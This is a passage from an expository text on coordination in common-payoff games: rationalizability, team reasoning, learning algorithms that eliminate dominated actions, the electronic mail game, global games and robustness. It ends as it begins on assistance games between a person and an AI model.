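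If the third agent is certain that the other two will go to the same place but thinks both places are equally likely, the equipment is worth 0.7 and either supply drop is worth 0.5. If it must treat their choices as independent, the equipment is never its best choice. The probability that the other two end up in the same place is at most the probability that the first agent goes to its likelier destination, so a supply drop there is always worth more. Elimination therefore removes the equipment only if beliefs must be independent.

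Brandenburger and Dekel think independent beliefs suit players in a laboratory, who sit in separate rooms and have no outside signal to coordinate on. They prefer correlated beliefs when players may be responding to common influences that the model leaves out. Software agents with the same training data seem closer to the second case. Repeatedly removing strictly dominated actions leaves the actions that are rationalizable under correlated beliefs. Requiring independent beliefs, as Bernheim does, can remove more.

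### Every equilibrium survives

Elimination removes no actions in Hi-Lo. High is a best response to High and Low is a best response to Low, so all four profiles are rationalizable, including both mismatches. Each action in the climbing game is also a best response to some belief, so all nine profiles are rationalizable, including the two worth −30.

Repeatedly eliminating actions that are never best responses cannot remove an action that an agent uses in a Nash equilibrium. Each such action is a best response to the others' equilibrium strategies, so it stays as long as their equilibrium actions do, and theirs stay for the same reason. A game with two or more equilibria therefore cannot have a unique rationalizable profile. Since random common-payoff games with ten actions per agent have more than five pure equilibria on average, deduction alone will rarely narrow them to a single profile.

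When a game has several equilibria, actions that none of the pure equilibria use can also be rationalizable. Bernheim pointed out that in a three-person game, one player may think that each of the others expects a different equilibrium. Suppose two agents each choose between an old and a new data format, and a third writes code for the old format, code for the new one, or a converter. The payoff is 3 if all three use the same format. A converter is worth 2 if the other two agents match and 1 if they don't, and everything else is worth 0. The only pure equilibria are all-old and all-new. But if the third agent expects one of the others to use the old format and the other to use the new one, it should write the converter.

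When actions lie on a continuous scale, there can be far more rationalizable strategies than equilibria. Bernheim proved that if best responses vary smoothly, two equilibria are enough to guarantee a continuum of rationalizable strategies. This is because replacing every point on a line between the equilibria with the best responses to that point produces an unbroken curve that still joins them, and repeating the process always produces another such curve.

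Bicchieri (1988), in *Strategic behavior and counterfactuals*, argued that when there are several equilibria, more than one belief can be rational, and no player can be certain which of these beliefs the others attribute to it. A theory then has to model how players form beliefs. If all players used the same theory of counterfactuals (what would follow if someone acted differently), their beliefs would eventually converge. But assuming that they all use the same theory goes beyond assuming that they are rational.

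The best profile in a finite common-payoff game is an equilibrium, so elimination never removes it. If exactly one profile survives, it must therefore be the best one. But if the agents' objectives differ even slightly, the only surviving profile can be the worst one.

Bernheim considered a refinement that removes some bad equilibria by assuming every action has at least a tiny probability, as if agents might choose by mistake. Suppose two agents get 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, but an agent has reason to prefer A unless it is certain that its partner will choose B. The refinement therefore rules out B. It has no effect in Hi-Lo, where Low is the best response whenever the partner is less than one third likely to choose High.

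Taking turns helps much more. If the second agent in Hi-Lo sees the first agent's choice, it will match it, and a first agent that foresees this will choose High. Bernheim showed that when agents move one at a time, see every earlier move and are never indifferent between outcomes, this backward reasoning leaves each with a single strategy. When the agents share a payoff, it leads to the best outcome even if there are ties, because an agent that is indifferent between two moves knows that its partners are too.

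### A case with one survivor

Two machines on a production line should each run at a speed *t*, which both controllers know, and should run at similar speeds to each other. If they choose speeds *a*₁ and *a*₂, their shared payoff is

−(*a*₁ − *t*)² − (*a*₂ − *t*)² − *k*(*a*₁ − *a*₂)²,

where *k* is the importance of matching. Suppose the first controller expects its partner's speed to average *m*. Setting the slope of the expected payoff to zero gives its best response, (*t* + *km*)/(1 + *k*). When *m* rises by 1, the best response rises by *k*/(1 + *k*), which is always less than 1.

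Suppose *t* is 50, *k* is 4, and the machines can run at any speed from 0 to 100. The best response to a partner at 0 is 10 and the best response to a partner at 100 is 90, so the first round removes everything outside 10 to 90. The second round leaves 18 to 82, and the third leaves 24.4 to 75.6. Each round keeps 80 per cent of the previous range. After 20 rounds, about 1 per cent of the original range is left, from roughly 49.4 to 50.6, and in the limit only 50 remains.

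Neither controller needed to assume that they would reach an equilibrium. The same shrinking works when each controller has only a private signal about *t*, but it then applies to rules for choosing a speed instead of to speeds. In both cases, the possible speeds must be limited. If any number were possible, every speed would be a best response to a more extreme speed by the other controller, and the first round would remove nothing.

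Elimination takes more rounds when matching is more important. Narrowing the possible speeds to 1 per cent of the original range takes 7 rounds when *k* is 1 and about 460 when *k* is 99. If the agents cared only about matching, every common speed would be an equilibrium and elimination would rule out nothing. Bernheim proved that agents that check their beliefs through enough layers choose something close to a rationalizable strategy, but he doubted that anyone would check enough layers in practice. Software can easily compute 460 rounds, but that doesn't settle whether an agent should trust its partner to have done the same.

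The general condition is that best responses contract. This means that when every agent in any two profiles switches to its best response to the others' actions, the distance between the profiles always shrinks by more than some fixed proportion. Repeating the switch then leads to a single profile. Bernheim proved that contraction leaves a unique survivor for two agents that make definite forecasts of each other's actions. With *n* agents, his stricter condition requires the new distance to be less than the old one divided by the square root of *n* − 1.

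The stricter condition matters even for teams that Radner's theorem covers. Suppose three pumps should together deliver 21 units, each can deliver from 0 to 21, and the shared payoff is −(*a* + *b* + *c* − 21)² − ½(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²). This payoff is strictly concave, and the only mutual best response is the team optimum, in which each pump delivers 6 units. A pump that expects the other two to deliver a total of *s* should deliver 14 − 2*s*/3, or nothing if that amount is negative. The first round of elimination therefore removes outputs above 14.

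After that the process stops, because every output from 0 to 14 is the best response to some total that the other two could deliver. All three pumps may deliver 14, each expecting the others to deliver nothing, which would supply twice the demand. With only two pumps and the same kind of payoff, only one output survives. Bernheim found the same difference in a standard model of competing firms. With two firms, only the equilibrium outputs are rationalizable, but with three or more, any output between zero and a monopolist's output is rationalizable.

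### The dispute over Hi-Lo

The claim that rational agents should choose High requires an assumption beyond individual best response. Harsanyi and Selten's payoff dominance axiom selects High, but an agent has reason to follow the axiom only if it expects its partner to follow it too. They also proposed a rival criterion, risk dominance, which compares how much the agents would lose by deviating alone from each equilibrium. The two criteria never conflict in a common-payoff game with two agents and two actions, because deviating from the better equilibrium always causes a larger loss.

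Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden turned instead to team reasoning, in which an agent asks what "we" should do, picks the best profile for the group, and does its own part without first predicting its partner's choice.

An agent that is unsure whether its partner reasons this way must again predict what the partner will do. In Sugden's version, a member's participation depends on some assurance about the others, and Bacharach's allows for a probability that a member will not reason as part of the team. Suppose each Hi-Lo player reasons as a team member with probability *w* and otherwise chooses Low. If the plan for team members is High, the expected payoff is 2*w*² + (1 − *w*)², while a plan of Low guarantees 1. High is the better plan only if *w* is above two thirds.

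At *w* = ½, for example, the High plan is worth 0.75 and the Low plan 1. If team members were following the High plan, an individual best responder would also choose High, because its partner would choose High half the time and a one-third chance is enough. So team reasoning can push agents towards High, but it can also lead them to reject a mutual best response that is bad for the group.

Donald Regan, like Hodgson, encountered this difficulty in moral philosophy. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), he considered two utilitarians who can each push a button. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. If neither pushes, each has followed the utilitarian rule, since pushing alone would have produced 0, but the result is worth 6 instead of 10.

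Regan proposed that agents should first identify who else is willing to cooperate, and then do their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. This handles an uncooperative partner sensibly. An agent whose partner will not push the button is a group of one, and its best plan is not to push either. But the agent has to find out how its partner makes decisions, which it cannot learn from the payoffs.

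A defender of individual rationality can object to both proposals that team reasoning seems either unnecessary or harmful. If an agent believes that its partner will choose High, High is already its best response, and if it believes that its partner will choose Low, following the team plan produces a mismatch. The best reply is that this objection assumes the agent already has a belief about its partner's choice, which best response doesn't supply in Hi-Lo. Two agents that know each other to be team reasoners have a reason to expect High that two best responders lack. For a designer, then, team reasoning is a property to build into both agents and make known to each.

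None of these proposals breaks a tie. When matching on X and matching on Y are both worth 10, payoff dominance does not select either, and both team reasoning and Regan's procedure produce two best plans. Team reasoning can select a single plan if there is also an action Z, worth 9 if both agents choose it. Agents that cannot tell X and Y apart would average 5 by choosing between them at random, so their best workable plan is Z.

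### Whether learning agents eliminate actions

Agents that don't know the payoffs might learn to avoid the actions that a reasoner would eliminate. The usual standard for learning algorithms, average regret that shrinks to zero, does not guarantee that they will. Suppose each agent in the tied game also has improved actions X+ and Y+, which coordinate just as X and Y do but add 1 to the shared payoff whatever the partner does. X and Y are now strictly dominated. If both agents alternate between X and Y in step, they get 10 every round. An agent that had always played X+, or always Y+, would have averaged 6, getting 11 in half the rounds and 1 in the others, so neither agent has regret.

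*Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2022) cites an example by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk that makes the same point. Swap regret, a stricter standard, measures how much an agent would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it used the first. This detects the problem above, since replacing X with X+ would always have helped. But swap regret can be low even when there are failures that involve several rounds of elimination.

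Wu, Xu and Yao (2022), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, demonstrate this in a game they call Diamond in the Rough. Two agents each have *K* numbered actions. Before scaling, an agent's payoff is the number of its own action, unless that number exceeds its partner's by too much, in which case its payoff is −*c*. The first agent's number can be one higher than its partner's without penalty, but the second agent's cannot be higher at all. Elimination removes the lowest actions in turn until, after 2*K* − 2 steps, only action *K* remains for each agent. This outcome is the best for both, although their payoff functions differ.

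With ten actions and a penalty of 10, Wu and colleagues consider an algorithm that guarantees swap regret of at most one part in a billion after 10 trillion rounds. Even with this guarantee, the agents may never have played the best profile and may have earned at most half its payoff. An agent can therefore have almost no incentive to change its actions and still be far from the ones it should be using.

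Many standard algorithms eliminate these actions eventually, but they can take exponentially long. Wu and colleagues prove this for a broad family that includes exponential weights, a common method that favours actions with high cumulative payoffs. If *K* is at least 3, *c* is at least 3*K*² and the learning rates never increase, then with probability at least one quarter, one of the agents gives its best action zero probability in every round up to 3^(*K*−2). For 20 actions, that is about 387 million rounds. The result holds even if the agents see the payoff that every action would have given.

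The delay comes from the agents' memory of past payoffs. Suppose an action has built up a lead of 1,000 points over its alternative in 1,000 rounds. If the partner then changes its behaviour and the action starts losing by one point a round, the agent needs another 1,000 rounds to abandon it. By then the next action to be eliminated may have built up a lead of 2,000. If the waiting time doubles at each step, 20 steps multiply it by about a million. In simulations with 20 actions and a penalty of 40, the standard algorithms had completed only five or six of the 38 steps after 100 million rounds.

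Wu and colleagues' own algorithm, Exp3-DH, gradually discounts old payoffs. In round *T*, a payoff from round *s* has a weight of (*s*/*T*)^β, where the designer sets β to about the number of elimination steps. With β at 20, a payoff from halfway through the history counts for about a millionth as much as a new one. If all agents use Exp3-DH, then with high probability they almost stop playing iteratively dominated actions. The number of rounds this takes is polynomial in the numbers of agents and actions and in the inverse of the smallest payoff gap. Each agent needs to see only noisy payoffs from its own actions. The guarantee doesn't cover teams that mix Exp3-DH with other algorithms, and Wang and colleagues point out that Exp3-DH has no guarantee on its regret.

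Wang and colleagues found a faster and simpler method. The agents start from any profile, and in each round of play, every agent in turn tries all its actions against the others' previous choices. All of them then switch to the actions that did best. A best response to actions that survive two rounds of elimination survives at least three, so each round of play takes the agents at least one round of elimination further. Without noise, the 20-action game needs 38 rounds of 40 trials, or 1,520 plays. With noise, the agents repeat each trial enough times to average it out. The method requires them to agree beforehand on whose turn it is to experiment.

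The method finds one profile of surviving actions without identifying all the survivors, which would be much harder. Wang and colleagues prove that even testing whether a single action survives can require trying it against nearly every combination of the other agents' actions. With ten agents and ten actions each, the other nine have a billion combinations. Wang and colleagues also give algorithms that start from a surviving profile and learn approximate correlated equilibria without using eliminated actions, again in polynomial time. In a correlated equilibrium, agents' choices may be linked.

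When a common-payoff game has a unique rationalizable profile, these algorithms lead the agents to the best outcome. In Hi-Lo, their guarantees rule out no outcome, because neither action can be eliminated. If one agent starts on High and the other on Low, their profile is already rationalizable, and Wang and colleagues' method can return it, with a payoff of 0.

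## Private information about the objective

The agents discussed so far have known their shared payoffs or measured them by trial. Often, though, each agent has only some private evidence about the objective. For instance, two assistants working for one client may each have read emails from her that the other has not seen. Each assistant then has to judge what she wants, and also what the other has concluded.

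### Types and Bayesian games

Game theorists model agents with private information about a shared objective as players in a Bayesian game. The game has a set of possible states, here the possible objectives, and a set of possible types for each agent. An agent's type is everything it knows privately. A common prior assigns a probability to every combination of a state and the agents' types. Each agent learns its own type and conditions the prior on it to form a belief about the state and the other agents' types. A strategy assigns an action to every type. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type's action is a best response to the other agents' strategies, given that type's belief.

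Suppose the client is equally likely to want a report in English or in French, and each assistant has seen its own note, which is correct 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. An assistant whose note says French is 80 per cent sure that she wants French. It is only 68 per cent sure that its partner's note also says French, because both notes are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04. A type therefore includes a hierarchy of beliefs about the objective, about the partner's belief about the objective, and so on. The objective is common knowledge only if the beliefs at every level are certain and correct.

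Noise of this kind can lower the best payoff that the agents can achieve, but it cannot stop the team optimum from being an equilibrium. With a common prior, each profile has a single expected payoff, the same for all agents, which they could calculate before any of them learned its type. The argument for games without private information then applies to each type: if one could gain by switching alone, the switch would raise an expected payoff that is already the highest possible. (If the agents' priors differed, they would calculate different expected payoffs for the same profile, and the argument would fail.)

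Morris and Ui (2025), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, state the same fact for potential games, a wider class. In these games, a single function called the potential captures every agent's gain from switching actions when the others don't. Any strategy profile that maximises the potential's expected value is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. When agents share a payoff, that payoff is itself a potential.

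### Why agents discount what they know

The two controllers on the production line want their machines to run at the right speed *t* and at similar speeds to each other, and *k* is the importance of matching. Suppose neither knows *t*. Speeds are measured as departures from the usual speed, and *t* follows a normal distribution with mean 0. Each controller sees *t* plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and the same variance. A controller working alone would estimate *t* as *w* times its reading *x*, where *w* is between 0 and 1 and falls as the noise grows. Its best forecast of its partner's reading is also *wx*, because the partner's error averages zero.

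If the partner multiplies its own reading by *c*, the best response to a reading of *x* is (*wx* + *kcwx*)/(1 + *k*). In a symmetric equilibrium this equals *cx*, which gives

*c* = *w*/(1 + *k* − *kw*).

When *w* is ½ and *k* is 4, *c* is 1/6. A controller that reads 12 would choose 6 if it worked alone, but in equilibrium it chooses 2.

The controller still believes that *t* is about 6. But it expects its partner to have read 6, and therefore to estimate *t* at 3 and to expect the controller to have read 3. Each further layer of belief is closer to the prior mean, which both know. The equilibrium speed is 2, a weighted average of all these estimates, with a weight of 20 per cent on 6, 16 per cent on 3, 12.8 per cent on 1.5 and so on. The more the agents care about agreement, the more weight falls on the later layers, and the less each agent uses its private reading.

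The equilibrium with this discounting is also the team optimum, by Radner's theorem, because the payoff is strictly concave and neither controller's action affects what the other observes. If *t* and the errors all have variance 1, the expected loss is about 1.67. If each controller followed its own best estimate, the expected loss would be 3, which is worse than the 2 from ignoring the readings altogether.

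A reading that both agents see reduces the loss much more than a private one. If the controllers had one shared reading with the same amount of noise, both would give it the full weight of ½ and the loss would fall to 1. If they could exchange their two readings, it would fall to two thirds. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, use the same reasoning to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when a central banker repeats something widely known. Traders also learn from a public statement what other traders have heard.

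### The electronic mail game

The controllers' payoffs change smoothly, so they adjust only slightly to weak evidence about the partner. When agents must choose between two separate actions, a little doubt can have a much larger effect. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives the best-known example.

The state is either *a* or *b*, and *b* has a probability below one half. Each agent gets *M* if both choose action A in state *a* or both choose action B in state *b*. If both choose the wrong action for the state, each gets 0. If they choose different actions, the one that chose B loses *L*, which is larger than *M*, and the other gets 0.

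Only the first agent sees the state. In state *b*, its computer automatically sends the second agent a message. Each computer confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message has a small probability *e* of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. If *e* is 1 per cent, the computers send 100 messages in total on average. Each agent then sees how many messages its own computer sent and chooses an action.

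In state *a*, choosing A never does worse than choosing B, so suppose the first agent chooses A. A second agent that has received nothing thinks state *a* is more likely than a lost message, so it chooses A too. If the first agent has seen state *b* and received no confirmation, either its message or the confirmation was lost. The first is slightly more likely, with probability 1/(2 − *e*), and in that case its partner chooses A. Choosing B would therefore lose *L* with probability above one half and win *M* with probability below one half, while choosing A loses nothing, so the first agent chooses A. A second agent that has received one message but no reply to its confirmation is in the same position, and the argument repeats for every number of messages.

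Both agents therefore choose A in state *b*, even after a hundred confirmations. Each knows that the state is *b*, knows that the other knows it, and so on through about a hundred layers, yet they behave as if no message had arrived. According to *Faulty Communication*, the conclusion also holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and when there are more than two players who meet in public but never all together.

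The confirmations are part of the reason the agents fail to coordinate. If the first agent's computer sent a single message and the second's could not reply, the first agent would weigh a probability 1 − *e* of winning *M* against a probability *e* of losing *L*. Both agents could then use B in state *b* when messages rarely get lost. With confirmations, if the first agent receives no reply, its message is more likely to have been lost than the confirmation. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) restores coordination in a similar way, with a mediator who informs both agents on equal terms. This works if the probability of a lost message is below a limit that depends on the payoffs.

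### When both agents bear the loss

Rubinstein's payoffs charge a mismatch to one agent only, so his game is not a common-payoff game. With a shared objective, both agents bear the loss:

| In state *b* | Rubinstein's payoffs | Shared payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose B** | *M* each | *M* each |
| **Both choose A** | 0 each | 0 each |
| **Only one chooses B** | −*L* for that agent, 0 for the other | −*L* each |

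Suppose mismatches cost both agents *L* in state *a* as well. Consider the plan in which the first agent chooses B whenever the state is *b*, and the second chooses B if it has received at least one message. The only doubtful case is again the first agent with no confirmation. Let *z* be 1/(2 − *e*), the probability that its message got lost. Choosing B gives −*L* with probability *z* and *M* otherwise. Choosing A gives 0 with probability *z*, but −*L* otherwise, because a partner that received the message has chosen B. So B is better when (1 − *z*)(*M* + *L*) is greater than *zL*, which simplifies to

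*eL* < (1 − *e*)*M*.

Under Rubinstein's payoffs, an agent could always avoid the loss by choosing A. With shared payoffs, A and B are about equally likely to cause a mismatch, and only B can earn the prize. If the prize *M* is 1 and the loss *L* is 2, the plan fails only when more than a third of messages are lost. With 1 per cent of messages lost, the agents get 0.97 on average in state *b*, compared with 0 if they always chose A.

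The plan is also worth more than always choosing A exactly when the inequality holds, so the agents give up on B only when it is not worth the risk. Sharing the loss makes coordination on B possible but does not guarantee it, because always choosing A is still an equilibrium. An agent that expects its partner to choose A should choose A too.

### Global games

In the electronic mail game, a small doubt ruled out the better outcome. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) showed that doubt can also determine which of two equilibria the agents play. In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a class of games, and each agent observes the drawn game with a little noise.

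Morris and Shin present an example in which two agents each decide whether to invest. An agent that doesn't invest gets 0. One that invests gets θ if its partner also invests and θ − 1 if its partner doesn't. If both agents know that θ is between 0 and 1, there are two pure equilibria, one where both invest and one where neither does, and eliminating dominated strategies rules out neither action.

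Suppose instead that θ could be any number and that each agent sees it with an independent normal error whose standard deviation is 0.1. An agent with a signal above 1 should invest whatever its partner does. An agent with a signal just below 1 knows its partner has a good chance of seeing a signal above 1, so it should invest too. The second round of elimination extends investment to signals above 0.85, the third to signals above 0.75 and the fourth to signals above 0.69. The same reasoning rules out investing at signals below 0, then below 0.15, 0.25 and 0.31. The two thresholds converge to ½, so the only strategy left is to invest if the signal is above ½ and not otherwise. This result holds however small the errors are.

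The cutoff is ½ because an agent at the cutoff considers its partner equally likely to have a higher or a lower signal, and so expects to gain θ − ½ by investing. Colman and Gold called it a fallacy to assume that the partner in Hi-Lo is equally likely to choose either action. In a global game, however, the agent at the cutoff correctly deduces this, and its choice determines everyone else's.

The result can be bad for both agents. If θ is 0.4, each would get 0.4 if both invested, but both signals will probably be below ½, in which case neither invests and both get 0. If each agent instead receives the average of their two payoffs, each gets θ when both invest, (θ − 1)/2 when only one does, and 0 when neither does. At the cutoff, the expected payoff from investing is the average of θ and (θ − 1)/2, while the expected payoff from not investing is the average of (θ − 1)/2 and 0. The mismatch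 payoff cancels, so the gain from investing is θ/2. The cutoff therefore moves to 0, and apart from errors in their signals, the agents invest exactly when both investing is better than neither investing.

### Risk dominance and the stag hunt

As the noise vanishes in a two-agent, two-action global game, only the risk-dominant equilibrium survives. Van Damme and Carlsson proved this for classes of games wide enough to include cases where each action is dominant. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two agents' losses from deviating alone. When the agents' positions are symmetric, it is also the one whose action is best against a partner equally likely to choose either action.

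With a shared payoff, the risk-dominant equilibrium is always the better one. Let the two equilibria be worth *H* and *h*, where *H* is larger, and let the two mismatches be worth *c* and *d*, both below *h*. The two deviations lose *H* − *c* and *H* − *d* at the better equilibrium, but only *h* − *c* and *h* − *d* at the worse one. All four losses are positive, so the product of the losses is larger at the better equilibrium, which makes it risk-dominant.

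This link fails when payoffs are private, as the stag hunt shows. Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. They get 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. If one hunter switches while the other doesn't, the one who switches loses 1 at the stag equilibrium and 3 at the hare equilibrium. Multiplying the two hunters' losses gives 1 for stag and 9 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant. A hunter does better by hunting stag only if the other is more than 75 per cent likely to hunt stag too.

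If the hunters pool their catch and split it equally, each gets 1.5 when their choices differ. A hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium alone now loses 2.5, and one who leaves the hare equilibrium alone loses 1.5. Multiplying the two hunters' losses gives 6.25 for stag and 2.25 for hare, so stag is risk-dominant, and a hunter needs to be only 37.5 per cent sure that the other will hunt stag to do the same. Pooling does not change the total catch from any combination of choices. A designer who rewards each agent for its own results can therefore push a team towards the safe but worse outcome, and rewarding every agent for the team's total can prevent this.

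The argument extends to larger teams in which all agents have the same two actions and only the number choosing each matters. Morris and Shin show that in symmetric global games where each agent's reason to act grows with the number of others who act, the agents end up choosing as if every split among the others were equally likely. Let *f*(*m*) be the shared payoff when *m* of *n* agents choose High. If every number of other agents choosing High, from 0 to *n* − 1, is equally likely, choosing High instead of Low gains on average

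[(*f*(1) − *f*(0)) + (*f*(2) − *f*(1)) + … + (*f*(*n*) − *f*(*n* − 1))] / *n* = (*f*(*n*) − *f*(0)) / *n*.

The intermediate payoffs cancel, so the agents choose High exactly when everyone choosing High is better than everyone choosing Low, however bad a split team would be. Each additional agent that chooses High adds more than the one before, so a split cannot be better than both all High and all Low.

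### Robustness in larger games

In 1997, Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris proposed a general test for games with more actions or less symmetry. An equilibrium of a game is robust to incomplete information if every Bayesian game whose payoffs are almost certain to match that game's has an equilibrium in which the agents almost always play the original one. The test is demanding because it allows any pattern of private information, including chains of doubt like those in the electronic mail game. Kajii and Morris found that even a game's only equilibrium can fail it.

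Either of two conditions guarantees that an equilibrium is robust. The first is that it is the game's only correlated equilibrium, a condition that games like Hi-Lo don't meet. The second depends on how sure each agent must be that the others will play their parts before its own part is a best response. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, the equilibrium is robust, and no other equilibrium is. In Hi-Lo, each agent must be at least one third sure that the other will play High, so the total is two thirds and only High is robust. For two agents with two actions each, this second condition selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. It becomes harder to satisfy as the number of agents grows.

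The condition also does not cover many common-payoff games. In the climbing game, the row agent may need to be up to 73 per cent sure of column 1 before it should play row 1, and the column agent up to 77 per cent sure of row 1, for a total of about 1.5. Ui (1998), in *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games*, proved that if a profile uniquely maximizes a potential function, it is robust to any perturbation in which agents whose payoffs differ from the original game's have a dominant action, such as a faulty program that always takes the same action. Since a shared payoff is its own potential, the unique best profile of any finite common-payoff game is robust in this sense.

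The proof resembles the argument for the team optimum. Suppose the probability that any agent is faulty is ε. Hold the faulty agents' actions fixed and choose the other agents' strategies to maximise the expected value of the stated payoff. The result is an equilibrium, because no sound agent can raise that value alone. It must also be at least as good as simply having every sound agent play its part in the best profile, which is worth at least (1 − ε) times the highest payoff plus ε times the lowest. An equilibrium worth that much has to produce the best profile most of the time. Ui's bound on the probability is

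1 − ε (highest − lowest)/(highest − second highest).

With a 1 per cent chance of a fault, this is at least 98 per cent in Hi-Lo. In the climbing game, where the relevant payoffs are 11, 7 and −30, it is about 90 per cent. So the best profile of the climbing game is robust, although the reinforcement learners that Claus and Boutilier tested missed it. Robustness means that an equilibrium near the best profile still exists, not that agents will find it.

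A stronger result holds for agents that reason by elimination in a global game. David Frankel, Stephen Morris and Ady Pauzner proved in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that a single profile survives elimination as the noise vanishes, with any number of agents and actions. Strategic complementarities mean that one can rank each agent's actions so that higher actions by the others make a higher action more attractive. In the version in Oyama's *Global Games* (2024), the unknown state is a single number, and the errors are bounded and independent of it.

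Which profile survives can depend on fine details of the noise. Morris and Shin argue informally that these details do not matter when one of the equilibria is robust, because that equilibrium must then be the one that survives. The climbing game has strategic complementarities if one ranks its actions 1, 3, 2. If the argument is right, agents that reasoned through a global game built around the climbing game would reach the outcome worth 11.

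Morris and Ui report a 2020 finding by Oyama and Takahashi about games with two actions per agent and strategic complementarities. Apart from special cases, the outcome in which everyone takes the higher action is robust only if the game has a monotone potential, a looser version of a potential function. This limits how far robustness results can extend when payoffs are private. A shared payoff already meets the requirement whenever everyone taking the higher action is its unique maximum.

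Morris and Ui consider agents who are uncertain about the objective even in the analyst's own model. In their main example, two agents with the same payoff face two equally likely states. Each gets 1 if their actions match in the first state or differ in the second, and 0 otherwise. If neither agent has any information, every action profile gives an expected payoff of ½, so every profile is an equilibrium, but none is robust.

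Suppose each agent also sees a fair coin flip, and the two coins match in the first state and differ in the second. Neither agent learns anything about the state from its own coin, but if each chooses its action based on its coin, they always get a payoff of 1. Morris and Ui construct a nearby game in which elimination forces almost exactly this behaviour. An analyst who knew what each agent believes but not how their evidence is linked would predict a payoff of ½.

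Their general theorem is that the robust outcomes of a potential game include those that maximise the expected potential when the agents may use hidden links of this kind. If the game also has strategic complementarities and only one ordinary equilibrium maximises the expected potential, that equilibrium is robust. For agents with a shared objective, hidden links can therefore raise the best payoff above what the analyst calculated, and can also make the calculated team optimum a poor prediction of what the agents do.

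### What counts as a small change

Weinstein and Yildiz's *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* seems to contradict all this. It shows that a small change to an agent's beliefs can make any rationalizable action the only rationalizable one. Both actions in Hi-Lo are rationalizable, so a small change could lead to either, and no theory that selects High would be robust to such changes.

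Both results are correct because they use different definitions of a small change. Kajii and Morris, and Ui, call a change small if the prior probability that the payoffs differ from the stated ones is small. Such a change can stop Low from being an equilibrium of Hi-Lo. Suppose a computer draws a whole number *n*. The probability of 0 is ε, and each later number is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before. The objective is Hi-Lo, except that when *n* is 0, the agents also get a bonus of 2 if the first agent chooses High. The first agent learns only which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, and so on contains *n*. The second learns only which of {0, 1}, {2, 3}, and so on contains it.

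If the first agent learns that *n* is 0, it chooses High. If the second agent knows only that *n* is 0 or 1, it considers 0 slightly more likely, so it expects High with a probability above one half, and High is its best response. If the first agent knows only that *n* is 1 or 2, it expects High for the same reason and also chooses it. The same reasoning leads every type to choose High, even if ε is one in a million. It doesn't work for Low, because an agent must be two thirds sure that the other will choose Low before choosing it too, and each step gives a probability only slightly above one half.

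Weinstein and Yildiz count a change as small if it barely alters an agent's first several layers of belief, even if it greatly alters the later layers or the prior. Under such a change, Low can spread from one type to the next. Suppose Hi-Lo and another objective are equally likely, and that under the other one each choice of High lowers the shared payoff by 10, whatever the partner does. The first agent sees the objective, and if it is Hi-Lo, the agents' computers exchange messages and confirmations as in Rubinstein's game, but each message gets lost with probability 0.6. A second agent that has received nothing chooses Low. A first agent that has seen Hi-Lo but received no confirmation is 71 per cent sure that its message got lost, so it chooses Low too. By the same calculation, so does every later type.

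If ten messages get through, the agents have about ten layers of knowledge that they are playing Hi-Lo, but Low is still the only rationalizable action. Ten messages get through only about once in 10,000 times when the objective is Hi-Lo, and the other objective had a prior probability of one half, so Kajii and Morris would not count this as a small change. Always choosing Low is the agents' only equilibrium, so it is also the team optimum on average. If the first agent chose High in Hi-Lo and the second chose High after receiving a message, they would get 2 only 40 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.8, which is less than the 1 they get from Low.

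Weinstein and Yildiz describe a related case in the investment game, based on work by Morris and Shin. Each agent sees a private signal, and both see a much less accurate public signal. A low enough public signal can still move the cutoff for investing close to 1, and a high enough one can move it close to 0. Even an agent with a very accurate private signal that θ is 0.6 may therefore invest or not, depending on the public signal.

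Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, argues that the Weinstein and Yildiz test is often too demanding. The test requires that each action could be dominant under some objective, which in effect drops every common-knowledge assumption about payoffs. A designer may have reason to keep some of these assumptions. For example, if all the agents run on one platform that blocks certain actions, no agent needs to consider objectives under which those actions would be dominant.

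Weinstein and Yildiz defend their measure for situations in which agents have beliefs but there was no earlier stage at which they shared a prior. Kajii and Morris's measure suits cases where the prior describes real frequencies, as when a designer draws a team of agents from known software and gives them tasks from a known distribution. If faults in such a team are rare, it still has an equilibrium close to the best profile. Two agents that meet in a situation neither designer anticipated have no such frequencies, and they may not be able to work out which action to take even with several layers of correct beliefs about the objective.

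## When one agent knows the objective and the other must infer it

In an assistance game, only the person has private information about the objective. Her actions change both the world and the assistant's beliefs, and the change in beliefs depends on how the assistant interprets her.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by a set of states, a set of actions for each party, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *b*; θ). Here *s* is the state, *a* is the person's action, *b* is the assistant's action, and θ is the reward parameter, which represents the objective. A common prior gives the probabilities of the starting state and of θ. The person learns θ and the assistant does not. In each round, both see the state, choose their actions at the same time, and then see each other's choice. The next state depends on the current one and both actions, possibly with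 some chance involved. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, so the shared payoff is the expected value of

*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …

The assistant can base its choices on the states and actions it has seen, but it does not see the rewards.

This is a Bayesian game in which the person's type is θ and the assistant has only one type. The payoff contains no separate reward for teaching or learning, so the person has a reason to teach only when a better-informed assistant would raise the payoff by more than the teaching lowers it.

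### What the coordinator calculates

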